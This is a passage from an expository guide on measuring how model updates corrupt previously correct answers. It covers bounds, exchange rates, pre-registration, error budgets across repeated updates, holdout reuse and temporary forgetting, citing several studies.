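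The release tool described in NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* calculates a 95% interval for the change in score, but passes a benchmark if the observed change is within the threshold. The guide says that a large drop on a small benchmark may be insufficient evidence, but by its own definitions the tool reports insufficient evidence only when there are fewer than ten paired items or the detailed results are missing.

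A one-point threshold on the observed change is unreliable on a small benchmark. If 22 of 200 answers change, as in the running example, an update with no true net effect would show a drop of more than one point 26% of the time. An update with a true net loss of two points would pass 41% of the time. The guide also applies the one-point limit to the AIME mathematics competition, which has 30 problems a year. With one attempt per problem, one more wrong answer lowers the score by 3.3 points, so the limit allows no net loss.

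When a learner starts with a low score, the guide's example policy also limits the relative drop to 2%. The guide's reason is that losing one percentage point is a 1.25% relative drop at 80% accuracy but a 10% relative drop at 10% accuracy. The same reason applies to measuring losses as a share of the answers that were right before the update.

Each of these thresholds applies to the average score, so none of them is a corruption bound. The update in the running example raises accuracy, so it would pass all of them despite its 8 corruptions. Kübler and colleagues quote a 2025 analysis that compared average accuracies and called 8-bit (FP8) models "effectively lossless across all model scales". In their own data, one such model had a corruption rate of 10.2%. To limit corruption with such a tool, a developer has to apply a separate bound to the list of lost items.

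### Raw corruption or corruption above the floor

The bound can apply to raw corruption or only to corruption in excess of the frozen control. In the running example, the excess is 1.9 points, with an approximate interval from −1.8 to 5.5. The excess therefore meets a bound of 6%, but it is unclear whether the raw rate does. If the bound is 2%, the raw rate breaks it, but it is unclear whether the excess does, because noise may explain most of the losses.

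The excess is the better measure for deciding whether to release an update. If the developer rejected the update, the old version would stay in service and its answers would keep varying as before, so that noise shouldn't count against the update. The harm calculation also gives a bound on the excess, since $H$ is the additional harm the organisation will accept.

Raw corruption is the right measure for a promise about consistency. If a supplier guarantees that a question answered correctly today will be answered correctly next month, the customer doesn't need to care whether a wrong answer came from the update or from rounding on the server. A learner's answers can then break the guarantee without any update. If they do, the developer has to make them more stable before any update can meet the bound.

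A bound on the excess has a weakness because it depends on the control. If the evaluator tests the frozen copy when the servers are busier, the extra noise raises the floor and makes the update look better. A separate limit on the floor helps. If the frozen copy loses more than, say, 4% of the at-risk items, the evaluator corrects the test before judging any update.

### Whether more gain should permit more corruption

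A fixed ceiling allows the same corruption whatever the update gains. An exchange rate allows more corruption when there is more gain. If one lost answer counts as much as $r$ gained ones, an update with $g$ gains and $c$ corruptions passes when

$$g>r\,c.$$

The update in the running example has 14 gains and 8 corruptions, so it passes for any rate below 1.75.

The advantage of an exchange rate is that it allows updates that leave users better off overall. Suppose an update corrects 30 of 40 wrong answers and corrupts 9 of 160 right ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90.5%, but the observed corruption rate is 5.6%, so a strict 5% ceiling would reject the update. The Alan Turing Institute notes that a limit on forgetting may conflict with the need to adapt to changing conditions.

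This argument assumes that gains and losses are comparable in value, that the people who lose share in the gains, and that the gains are real. The first assumption holds for interchangeable questions that test one skill, but not when the gains are answers about film titles and the losses are answers about drug doses.

A defender of exchange rates can answer the second concern by arguing that most users will gain more than they lose over many updates. This argument works if losses are spread randomly across users. But if each update improves answers in English and spoils a few in Welsh, the users who ask in Welsh bear the losses every time.

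The regulators differ on the third premise. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency doesn't let researchers plan a wider margin based on an expected advantage. Once a trial has demonstrated the advantage, the agency weighs it against the loss when deciding on approval. The European position suits updates better, because developers usually expect their updates to bring gains. In the running example, the net rise in accuracy is 3 points with an interval from −1.6 to 7.6, so the test hasn't shown that the gains outweigh the losses even at an exchange rate of 1.

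An exchange rate also allows the most corruption in the learners with the most room to improve. Suppose two learners are each tested on 200 questions, and an update corrects 35% of each learner's wrong answers. With $r=2$, a learner that starts at 50% accuracy could lose 17 of its 100 right answers and still pass, while one that starts at 95% could lose only 1 of 190. Someone who treats the questions as interchangeable can accept this because the weaker learner improves far more, but someone who relies on one of those 17 answers has no reason to accept it.

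The objections to a fixed ceiling are easier to answer. An up-to-date answer key prevents changed facts from counting as corruption. A developer can often split an update that exceeds the ceiling and release only the part that does no damage. If a correction can't wait, the developer can make a documented exception for that update without loosening the bound for later ones.

The two rules can also be used together, first setting a ceiling on each group of items where individual losses matter to rule out the worst updates, then using an exchange rate to choose among the rest. The European Medicines Agency uses the same order, in which meeting the margin doesn't by itself settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Neither rule limits the total over a long series of updates, because each update gets the full allowance again.

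### Items with no permitted loss

For some items, no corruption rate above zero is acceptable. If a learner used to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent and now complies with one in fifty, few developers would release it, even though its corruption rate on those requests is only 2%. The rule for such items is that any new failure stops the update until somebody has examined it.

Requests that the learner must always refuse should be listed and judged separately, because an average can hide failures on them. The documentation of eval-harness, a small testing tool, warns that an overall threshold can miss a decline in a group of safety items if the total score holds steady. Yet one of its examples lets the pass rate for refusal quality drop by up to 5, presumably percentage points. That tolerance may suit a measure of how politely the learner refuses, but it is too loose for requests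 the learner must always refuse.

Zero tolerance is a rule about what to do after a failure, and passing it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. After no failures on 50 prompts, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate for similar prompts is still 5.8%. Repeated attempts matter more for dangerous requests than for ordinary questions, because an attacker can ask again. A learner that complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts. A rule that counts an item as correct when the learner refuses on most attempts would miss this risk. Ruling out a compliance rate of 1% on a single prompt with 95% confidence takes 299 independent attempts without a failure.

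Random failures make a long list unworkable. If each of 500 items had a 0.5% chance of failing in an unchanged learner, 92% of updates would trigger at least one alarm, and developers would soon ignore them. The list should therefore contain only items whose failure, even once, would justify stopping a release. When an item fails, the evaluator repeats the prompt many times with both the updated learner and the frozen copy. If the frozen copy fails about as often, the update hasn't been shown to cause the fault, but the fault still needs repair because the version in service has it too.

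A learner could pass a list of dangerous requests by refusing everything, so each request needs a harmless counterpart, such as a question about how hospitals treat nerve-agent poisoning. Refusing a harmless question is ordinary corruption and falls under the ordinary bound.

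## Fixing the threshold and the analysis in advance

An evaluator who sees the results before choosing the corruption bound, the denominator, the exclusions or the rule for cut-off answers can choose them so that the update meets the bound. Pre-registration prevents this by requiring a dated record of the hypotheses, thresholds and analysis before the evaluator sees the data. Others can then compare the report with the plan.

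### One test, three verdicts

In the running example, the learner lost 8 of its 160 at-risk questions. Suppose again that the answers to 5 of the 8 hit the length limit. The evaluator could count these as wrong or leave them out, and could divide by the at-risk questions or by all the questions. The table gives the Wilson interval for each choice and the verdict for three possible bounds.

| Denominator | Cut-off answers | Corruption | Bound of 2% | Bound of 5% | Bound of 8% |
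|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk questions | wrong | 8/160 = 5.0% (2.6–9.6%) | broken | undecided | undecided |
| All questions | wrong | 8/200 = 4.0% (2.04–7.7%) | broken | undecided | met |
| At-risk questions | left out | 3/155 = 1.9% (0.7–5.5%) | undecided | undecided | met |
| All questions | left out | 3/195 = 1.5% (0.5–4.4%) | undecided | met | met |

Each of these choices is defensible. The negative flip rate divides by all questions, and a cut-off answer is weak evidence of what the learner knows. A reader who sees only the last row can't tell whether the evaluator chose it for those reasons or because it passes.

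Choosing the analysis after seeing the results can make an update much more likely to pass. Suppose an update has a true corruption rate of exactly 5% when cut-off answers count as wrong. With the at-risk questions as the denominator, it would meet a 5% bound about 1% of the time. If the evaluator could also choose to use all 200 questions as the denominator, the update would pass about 4% of the time. If five in eight losses were cut-off answers and the evaluator could also leave those out, the update would pass about 65% of the time.

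The choice of questions can also have a large effect. Shepard compared a language model's answers from the full text of patient records with its answers from a compressed memory of them. The memory scored 23.0 points lower across all 200 questions, and 29.5 points lower on 149 questions selected without regard to how well any method did. On the 156 questions that the model got right from the full text, the gap was 35.3 points. In that last selection, as with at-risk items, the baseline is 100% by construction.

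### What to write down

A registration for a corruption test must specify every choice that could change the verdict. The registration for the running example could contain the following entries.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference set | These 200 questions, their answer key, the prompts and the grader, with a hash of each file |
| Baseline run | One answer per question from the version now in service; the questions it gets right are at risk |
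| Measure | Corrupted questions divided by at-risk questions, with a 95% Wilson interval |
| Bound | 5%, with the harm calculation behind it |
| Control | A frozen copy, tested alongside the update; if it loses more than 4% of the at-risk questions, the evaluator repairs the test first |
| Seeds | Seed 1 for the version to release; seeds 2 and 3 to show how much training runs vary |
| Resampling unit | Single questions, because no two share a source |
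| Stopping rule | One test on all 200 questions, with none added later |
| Cut-off or unreadable answers | Wrong, with their share stated for both versions |
| Undecided result | The old version stays in service; another test needs new questions and a new registration |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so anyone can check that the evaluator used the registered questions. The prompts also need a hash, because their formatting can affect accuracy. The copy of the language model that Shepard downloaded came with the wrong conversation template, and using it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 4.8 points.

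The rule for unreadable answers can change a verdict. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered four studies of harnesses (the prompts, settings and answer-reading programs around a model whose weights stay fixed). In the second study, a stricter answer-reading program changed one of 13 verdicts from "holds" to "fails".

Before registering the plan, the evaluator should also calculate how often a good update would pass. In the example, an update with a true corruption rate of 1% would meet the 5% bound about 78% of the time, but one with a rate of 3% rarely would. If the developer expects updates with rates near 3%, the test needs more questions.

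### Thresholds and what became of them

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) asked whether a model that controls a simulated robot arm should keep its past experience in its weights or look it up in a memory store. The arm had to come within 5 centimetres of a target. One version trained on lessons from earlier attempts and on a more experienced teacher's reasoning and movements, while another trained only on the teacher's movements. Tu's criterion for a benefit from the lessons was a rise of at least 10 percentage points in the success rate, significant at the 2% level.

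The versions succeeded in 26 and 25 of 100 attempts. Tu withdrew the claim that training experience into the weights helps, but didn't conclude that it has no effect, because the interval for the difference ran from −11 to 13 points. The test was also too small for its own criterion. A difference had to reach 14.2 points to be significant, so an observed rise of 10 points would have failed. If the true rise were 10 points, the test would have detected it only about one time in four. Raising that chance to 80% would have required roughly 420 attempts per version. For a second task, Tu made this calculation in advance and omitted the comparison because it would almost certainly have been uninformative.

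Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, registered in advance how a disappointing result would change their claim. Language models had to decide whether a service could act, using either a full log of granted and withdrawn permissions or a short summary of the permissions currently in force. Guo and Guo predicted that the summary would beat the log by a set margin. After 256 events, it was only 4 points better for gpt-oss-120b, a strong reasoning model. This was below the margin, so their rule required them to limit the claim to longer logs. At 1,024 events the lead was 12 points, with an interval from 7 to 17, and a repeat with another sampling seed gave 9 points. Without the rule, they could have lowered the margin or reported only the longest logs.

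Shepard registered tolerances of 5 and 10 points for an experiment on how outdated a memory could become, but never ran it. In analysing a different experiment, Shepard reused the 10-point tolerance to decide which ways of delivering corrections were workable, and labels this a convention adopted during analysis. Using the 5-point tolerance instead would not have changed the result, because every method fell at least 20 points short. But a method that fell 7 points short would have passed at 10 points and failed at 5, so the choice made during analysis would have decided the verdict.

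Another of Shepard's registered comparisons required detecting a 5-point gap, which would have taken 951 questions, but the test had only 280. Shepard recorded the comparison as impossible to resolve instead of switching to a larger gap that the test could detect.

Xu and Chen used 40% of the items to search for better prompts, 20% for replication and 40% for the final test. They froze each plan before running any model on the replication or test items, and kept all questions about the same person in the same part. One hypothesis was that a model with its written reasoning switched off would score at most 5 points below a more elaborate harness. As with a corruption bound, the verdict (held, failed or inconclusive) depended on where the interval for the difference lay relative to −5 points.

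In the first study, the simple setting met this criterion in 7 of 9 comparisons with a harness that made a second attempt whenever the first ran out of space. Across the first two studies, 43 of the 44 verdicts on their three main hypotheses were the same in the replication data and the final test. The remaining verdict was inconclusive in the replication data.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) is an earlier case of registration in continual learning. It argued that learners can temporarily forget old tasks when they start a new one, even if training includes all the old data. The registered experiments combined replay of old examples with gradient projection, which adjusts weight changes to protect earlier tasks. The combination showed no clear and consistent benefit, and the researchers published that result.

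### When the plan changes

A registered plan can still be changed, but the changes are visible. Tu lists 16 numbered amendments, thirteen of them made before any student model was trained. In the fourteenth, Tu chose the statistical test after collecting the data but before calculating any p-values. This is weaker protection than registering the test in advance, because the success counts were already visible in the logs. The concern is small here, since the two candidate tests agreed on every registered comparison. The fifteenth, made after the main results, registered follow-up runs, and the last corrected a unit of measurement.

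Xu and Chen applied some of their rules even when they were inconvenient. One benchmark had 977 test items instead of the required 1,000, so they treated its results as exploratory. In the fourth study, they didn't record hashes of the exact prompts before the first replication run, so they downgraded all of that study's results to descriptive.

They also made two exceptions. They once waived a rule for stopping a run, and they settled an ambiguous verdict rule after seeing the outputs. The ambiguity affected only one verdict, which could be either "fails" or "inconclusive", and they report the totals under both interpretations.

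Changes made after a pilot are harder to judge. Before the freeze, Xu and Chen twice changed which comparisons were primary for one hypothesis, after the pilot had shown which settings produced more readable answers. The final test used different items, so it could still have contradicted the pilot, but the hypothesis partly predicted something they had already seen.

An evaluator can use a pilot to estimate a corruption test's noise floor and choose the number of questions. The bound should stay the same unless the pilot reveals something new about the harm of a wrong answer. If a pilot shows 3 losses in 50 questions (6%) and the evaluator then raises the bound from 5% to 8%, recording the change in a dated amendment doesn't make the new bound more credible. The final test also has to exclude the pilot questions, because they would otherwise influence both the plan and the result.

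### Which studies counted losses

None of these studies registered a bound on corruption, but two contain enough detail to calculate it for some comparisons. The counts for Tu compare the same weights without and with the memory store, and each attempt starts from the same position. The counts for Shepard compare the compressed memory before and after training.

| Comparison | Right before | Lost | Gained | Corruption rate |
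|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu, first task (100 attempts) | 15 | 10 | 44 | 67% |
| Tu, harder task (100 attempts) | 14 | 3 | 9 | 21% |
| Shepard, patient records (1,000 answers) | 487 | 90 | 195 | 18% |

On Tu's first task, the memory raised the success rate by 34 points, but the arm failed from 10 of the 15 starting positions where it had succeeded without memory. This doesn't prove that the memory did damage, because the arm failed in 51 of 100 attempts with memory and would have failed from 7 or 8 of those 15 positions if earlier success made no difference. A frozen control without memory would show how many of the 15 successes the arm could repeat. The harder task has too few at-risk attempts for a useful estimate, and its exact interval runs from 5% to 51%.

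The 90 losses in Shepard's experiment are less likely to be noise. They probably reflect the training, because the model always chose its most likely answer, and in another of Shepard's experiments only 3 of 388 answers differed between repeated launches. However, the losses come from a single comparison, and a confidence interval would have to account for several questions being about the same patient.

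Guo and Guo's study shows how registration works, but it compares average accuracy across logs of different lengths, which doesn't measure corruption. Hess and colleagues measure forgetting over whole tasks, which doesn't identify corrupted items either.

Xu and Chen count one kind of loss, correct answers that become unreadable when the harness changes. For one small model on school mathematics, switching off written reasoning raised accuracy by about 11 points but turned 5.3% of the answers from correct to unreadable. Their figures combine the other losses with gains, and the change they tested was to the model's settings rather than a result of learning.

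### What registration cannot repair

A corruption bound needs a justification based on harm, because registering an arbitrary bound doesn't make it less arbitrary. A developer could register a bound of 30%, follow the plan exactly and still release an update that corrupts a quarter of the answers people rely on.

Registering a threshold in advance can make a convenient number look principled. In the study of rebuilding memories, Shepard calls a gap of up to 10 points workable and describes 10 points as the smallest gap the data could detect. That is a good reason to say the test can't find smaller gaps, but it doesn't show that users can tolerate them.

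A registered analysis can also run on a faulty test. Xu and Chen began their work after finding that an earlier program had sent the model the correct answer along with each question. Repeating the earlier work on a second dataset had not revealed the leak, because the program made the same mistake there. Xu and Chen then introduced known faults into their own tests. In 9 of 20 usable combinations of fault and model, replication reproduced the distortion instead of exposing it, although in 7 of those 9 the design largely determined the size of the distortion in advance.

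If the answer key leaks in a corruption test, almost any update will look harmless. The evaluator can detect this problem by also testing a deliberately damaged copy of the learner, which should fail. Reading a sample of the exact prompts takes less work and may reveal the cause.

Where the evaluator keeps the plan also matters. Tu's amendments are in a public code repository, and Guo and Guo print their registration log in the paper. Shepard keeps an append-only record that identifies results by their hashes. Readers can compare such plans with the results, but a file in a developer's own repository is weak proof of when it was written. The usual version-control software takes dates from the user's computer, and the owner can rewrite the history before making it public. A developer could also write several private plans and later show only the one that succeeded.

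An independent public registry reliably dates a plan because the developer doesn't control the timestamp. It also makes alternatives harder to hide, if the developer registers every test and not only the successful ones. Registration doesn't ensure that the plan is followed, however. Xu and Chen registered their fourth study on such a site, the Open Science Framework, but this was the study whose results they had to downgrade. An evaluator who needs to keep the reference questions secret can publish a hash of the complete plan and reveal the plan later.

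Evaluators who register a plan can still look for unexpected effects, as long as they report them separately from their predictions. The largest effect in Tu's original runs, a 34-point rise from adding a memory store to the same weights, was not one of the registered comparisons. Tu reported it as exploratory, then registered a prediction that three other sets of weights would reach a success rate of 45 to 55% with the same memory. They reached 53, 53 and 55%, up from 25, 26 and 19%.

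A discovery may also fail to recur. In Xu and Chen's second study, an automatic search for better prompts raised a model's accuracy by 34 points, but only to about the baseline of always giving the most common answer. They registered a third study to see whether this happened elsewhere. On a test of sentiment in financial news, all four searches beat that baseline by more than 5 points. The original result may still be correct for its own model and task, but it doesn't hold for such searches in general.

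If an evaluator finds that 4 of the 8 losses in the running example concern drug doses, they should report this even though the plan didn't mention drug doses. The finding is a good reason to delay the release and examine those answers. To estimate how much the update damages knowledge of drug doses, the evaluator needs new questions on the subject and must register a plan before testing them.

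## Testing again after every update

Suppose the learner in the running example gets a new update every month. If the evaluator runs the same test each time, the losses that each test permits add up, the chance of at least one false verdict rises, and the learner gradually comes to fit the reference set.

### Small losses that add up

If each update corrupts 2% of the answers that are still right, and none of them recovers, the share lost after $k$ updates is

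$$1-(1-0.02)^k.$$

After 20 updates, the learner would have lost 33% of its right answers (53 of 160), although no single update removed more than about three. If each update also restored 10% of the lost answers, the loss would be about 15% after 20 updates and would level off near 17%.

An evaluator who tests against the previous version measures only the latest 2% loss, and has to test against the original version to measure the whole loss. Testing against the original also takes fewer items to show that the total loss is below 5%: 59 at-risk items without a loss are enough. To show the same by limiting each of 20 updates separately, the evaluator would have to hold each update to a 0.26% loss, which takes about 1,170 such items per update.

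A test that compares a learner only with its original version does not detect the loss of later gains. A learner that has improved from 80% to 90% accuracy could fall back to 80% and still pass.

### Drift in approved medical software

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They considered an update acceptable if it raised at least one of these and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

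In one simulation, each proposed update made either sensitivity or specificity 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. The table shows the specificity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 repeats. Sensitivity was within half a point of specificity.

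| Policy | Steadily worsening updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.2% |

Comparing with the last approved version let through about nine updates that made the model worse, which together lowered performance by almost 7 points. Comparing with the original version prevented that but did badly in the other simulation, because the original was by then too weak a standard to screen out bad updates. The policy approved about 42 updates there, both good and bad. Only comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations.

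That policy also limits false approvals, so it accepts good updates more slowly. When every proposed update was a large improvement, specificity over the whole period averaged 75.3% under that policy and 77.0% under the policy that used only the last approved version.

The results also depend on a stable patient population. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, the strict policy ended at 63.2%, while the original version would have ended at 77.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also warns that such error control assumes unchanging data, and looks for policies that tolerate shifts. A fixed reference set avoids these shifts but may slowly stop representing what users ask.

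These simulations concern average performance, but the same policy works for single items. The evaluator keeps the results of every released version and treats an item as at risk if any version answered it correctly. Lucky answers would gradually lengthen the list of at-risk items, so the evaluator should add an item only if a version solves it in a high proportion of repeated attempts.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

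A test at the 5% level flags a harmless update one time in twenty. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. False passes also become more likely with repeated testing. If a developer keeps resubmitting slightly altered updates whose true corruption rate equals the bound, at least one of the first 20 will probably pass.

An error budget limits the total chance of error across all updates. The simplest plan divides 5% equally among a known number of updates. If the number is unknown, the evaluator can give update $t$ a share of $0.05/(t(t+1))$, because these shares never add up to more than 5%. Both plans work even if the tests are not independent. The table shows the effect on the twentieth update, with a corruption bound of 3%.

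| Budget | Permitted error in test 20 | At-risk items needed with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 5% | 99 |
| 5% shared equally among 20 tests | 0.25% | 197 |
| 5% shared among unlimited tests | 0.012% | 297 |

The last plan becomes stricter with every update, until hardly any good update can pass. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds, so the budget used on old tests becomes available again. One of their policies also restores some of it when an update proves to be a real improvement. But they acknowledge that neither of these two policies can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that a fully automatic process may not be the best solution, and that experts could, for example, do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in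 between.

### Looking at the results early

An evaluator may also want to check one update several times as answers come in and stop once the result is clear. Repeated checking with ordinary 95% intervals raises the error rate. If the evaluator checks after each fifth of a large sample, at least one of the five intervals will miss the true value about 14% of the time.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals that is valid over an unlimited period, so with 95% probability every interval contains the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that an analyst can therefore recalculate continuously and use the data to decide when to stop.

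For a corruption rate, one such sequence follows from a short argument. If all rates from 0 to 100% were equally plausible, every possible number of losses among $n$ items would have the same probability, $1/(n+1)$. The evaluator divides this by the probability of the observed count $x$ under a particular rate $p$. If $p$ is the true rate, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks. The interval therefore consists of all the rates for which

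$$\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}>\frac{0.05}{n+1}.$$

For 8 losses among 160 items, the interval that allows early stopping runs from 1.1% to 13.4%. The Wilson interval, which is valid for one planned look at the results, is narrower, running from 2.6% to 9.6%. If 8 of the first 40 at-risk answers had been wrong, the whole early-stopping interval would already have been above 5%, and the evaluator could have skipped the other 120 questions. The questions have to be asked in random order.

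A confidence sequence covers repeated checks of a single update, but each new update needs its own sequence and its own share of the error budget. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives approximate sequences for estimates that have no exact one. These rely on large samples, so an exact sequence is better when there are only a few losses.

### Fitting the reference set

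Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an update, each with a true corruption rate of 5%, and releases the one with the fewest losses among the 160 items. If the versions' losses are independent, the released version will show about 4 losses on average, or 2.5%. Choosing it by its score makes its measured corruption rate about half its true rate, even though no version was trained on the questions.

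Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 random measurements per case and unrelated labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They selected measurements that correlated with the labels in both the training data and a separate holdout set of 10,000 cases. A classifier built from 500 of these measurements scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

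Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The program compares the scores on the training data and the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. Because most replies reveal little about the holdout set, the analyst can hardly overfit to it. In the experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

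To use this for updates, an evaluator could give the developer an open set of questions and keep a second set hidden. The evaluator would use the hidden set only to check that the corruption rate on the open set is real.

The formal guarantee is that all answers will probably be accurate as long as the number of overfitted results stays within the budget. The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. But the constants are so large that the theorem requires about 4.8 million items for 32 tests accurate to 5 points with 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. The method may still help with a set of 200 questions, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers a related method for a wider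 class of hypotheses and recommends using it to confirm findings before publication.

### The price of telling developers the result

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that automatically tests every new version of a model. The user sets a condition, such as "at least two points more accurate than the old model", along with a tolerance and a permitted chance of error. The system calculates how many labelled items the test needs and raises an alarm when the test set has been used the planned number of times.

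The number of test items needed depends on what the developer learns from each test. If the results stay secret, the system divides the permitted chance of error among the $H$ planned tests. If the developer sees "pass" or "fail" each time, the system divides it by $2^H$, because there are $2^H$ possible histories of results and each could lead to a different next model. The table shows the number of items needed to measure a model's accuracy in 32 tests with a 0.01% chance of error.

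| What the developer sees | Accurate to 5 points | Accurate to 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| Pass or fail after each test | 6,279 | 156,956 |

Comparing two models takes about four times as many items, but much of the increase is avoidable when the models rarely disagree. If at most 10% of the predictions change, 67,000 items are enough for 32 comparisons accurate to one point, with feedback after each. Only items with changed predictions need labels, so each update takes about 2,200 labels.

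By the same reasoning, a corruption test that allows no losses needs 99 at-risk items to exclude a corruption rate of 3% with 95% confidence. A series of 32 such tests needs 213 items if the results are kept secret and 827 if there is feedback. With 827 items, even an update with a true corruption rate of 0.1% would fail more than half the time, so a practical plan would allow some losses and use even more items.

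Renggli and colleagues also offer a compromise in which the developer sees every result, but the evaluator must replace the test set after the first update that passes. Every result before that is a failure, so each set needs no more items than it would if the results were kept secret. The compromise suits a condition that updates seldom meet, because if most updates pass, the evaluator needs a new set almost every time.

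Their system can also limit the share of changed predictions, which requires no answer key. This share is an upper limit on the share of corrupted items, though often a loose one. If the update in the running example also replaced 10 wrong answers with other wrong answers, 16% of the answers would have changed but only 4% would be corrupted.

The guarantee assumes that the developer learns only whether each update passed or failed. A developer who sees which eight questions the learner lost can fix those eight answers without fixing anything else. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) presents a related system for managing overfitting during continuous development.

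### Replacing questions and linking the sets

Developers need to see lost answers to find out what went wrong, so hiding every question forever isn't practical. After a test, the evaluator can move a whole batch of questions to the developers' open set and add a new batch to the hidden one. Renggli and colleagues likewise hand an exhausted test set to the developers. If the evaluator removed only the lost questions, the remaining ones would be those that updates rarely damage, and later updates would look safer than they are.

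The evaluator also has to retire questions that leak into training data or whose answers go out of date, and should write the rule for retiring them before seeing the results of the next update. Replacing a quarter of the set each time is reasonable, since each question is then used in four tests and consecutive tests share three quarters of their questions.

New questions can be harder or more fragile than the old ones, so a jump in corruption after switching question sets may come from the questions rather than the update. The best protection is to keep a working copy of each released version, including its notes. The evaluator can then test the original version on the new questions, record which ones it gets right, and measure the accumulated loss without the old set.

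If the old versions are no longer available, the evaluator needs to test the same update on both the old and new question sets. Suppose the update corrupts 8 of 160 at-risk items in the old set and 13 of 160 in the new one. The difference of 3 points suggests that the new questions are more fragile, but its interval runs from about −2 to 9, so one update is not enough to calculate a conversion factor. Until the evaluator has tested several updates on both sets, starting a new series of results is safer than rescaling the old one.

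### Losses during learning

The tests described so far come after each update. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested much more often and found that when a network began a new task, its accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply and then partly recovered. They call this drop the stability gap. It occurred even with methods designed to prevent forgetting, such as replaying stored examples, and was larger when the new task was less similar to the old ones.

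De Lange and colleagues trained a network to recognize 100 kinds of image in 20 tasks. Its final average accuracy was 32.9% over all tasks and about 31% over the first 19, the latter calculated from the published figures. For each of those 19 tasks, they also recorded the network's lowest accuracy at any point after learning it. The average of these lows depended on how often they tested.

| Test after every | Average lowest accuracy on earlier tasks |
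|---|---|
| 1 training step | 0.5% |
| 10 steps | 1.4% |
| 100 steps | 3.1% |
| 1,000 steps | 3.6% |

Each test used 1,000 images per task, so chance can't explain a fall from about 31% to almost zero, even though the lowest of many test results is partly due to bad luck.

Similar dips occur in language models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes an initial fall and recovery when developers continue pre-training a model on new data, and says that theory does not yet explain it well. Scores also fluctuate late in ordinary pre-training, so a test of a single checkpoint may give an unusually high or low score. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that combining several checkpoints reduces the fluctuation.

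Recent evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reported that training with evolution strategies progressively damaged earlier skills. This method tries many random changes to a model's weights and moves towards those that score best. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, argue that the damage is mostly drift that often reverses. They trained a model with three billion weights on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps but returned to its original level by the end of training.

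A summary by Cognizant, which employs the paper's researchers, calls this "temporary drift, not permanent damage" (*LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting*, 2026). The paper's own averages don't support such a general description. Over three runs with the same settings, HellaSwag accuracy ended an average of 8.2 points below its starting level, with large differences between runs, and the averages for all five other earlier tasks were also lower. Accuracy can recover, but an evaluator can't assume that it will. The settings also matter, since trying 256 random changes per step instead of 30 almost eliminated the average final loss of accuracy.

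All these results are average accuracies, so a claim of recovery still needs a check that the same items are right again.

For growing memories, Dong and colleagues propose two measures based on running accuracy, the share of answers so far that were right. One is the drop from its peak to its final value, and the other is the rise from its minimum to its final value. They rate a fall followed by a recovery as acceptable. But as defined, both measures depend heavily on the first question. If the learner gets it wrong, running accuracy starts at zero, so the rise equals the final accuracy whatever happened in between. Retesting a fixed reference set at regular intervals avoids this problem.

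### When a temporary loss counts

A temporary loss matters if someone relies on the learner during that time. If a developer trains a copy offline and releases only the finished version, a dip during training harms nobody. But users get wrong answers during the dip if the learner keeps training while it serves them. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls some of the incoming data could trigger a dip deliberately.

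The harm depends on how long the loss lasts as well as how deep it is. Suppose users ask 8,000 questions a month that the learner used to answer correctly. Corruption of 30% for one day causes about 80 wrong answers, while corruption of 5% for the whole month causes 400, so the brief dip is less serious for ordinary questions. But even a one-day loss is unacceptable for some items, such as a dangerous request that the learner must refuse.

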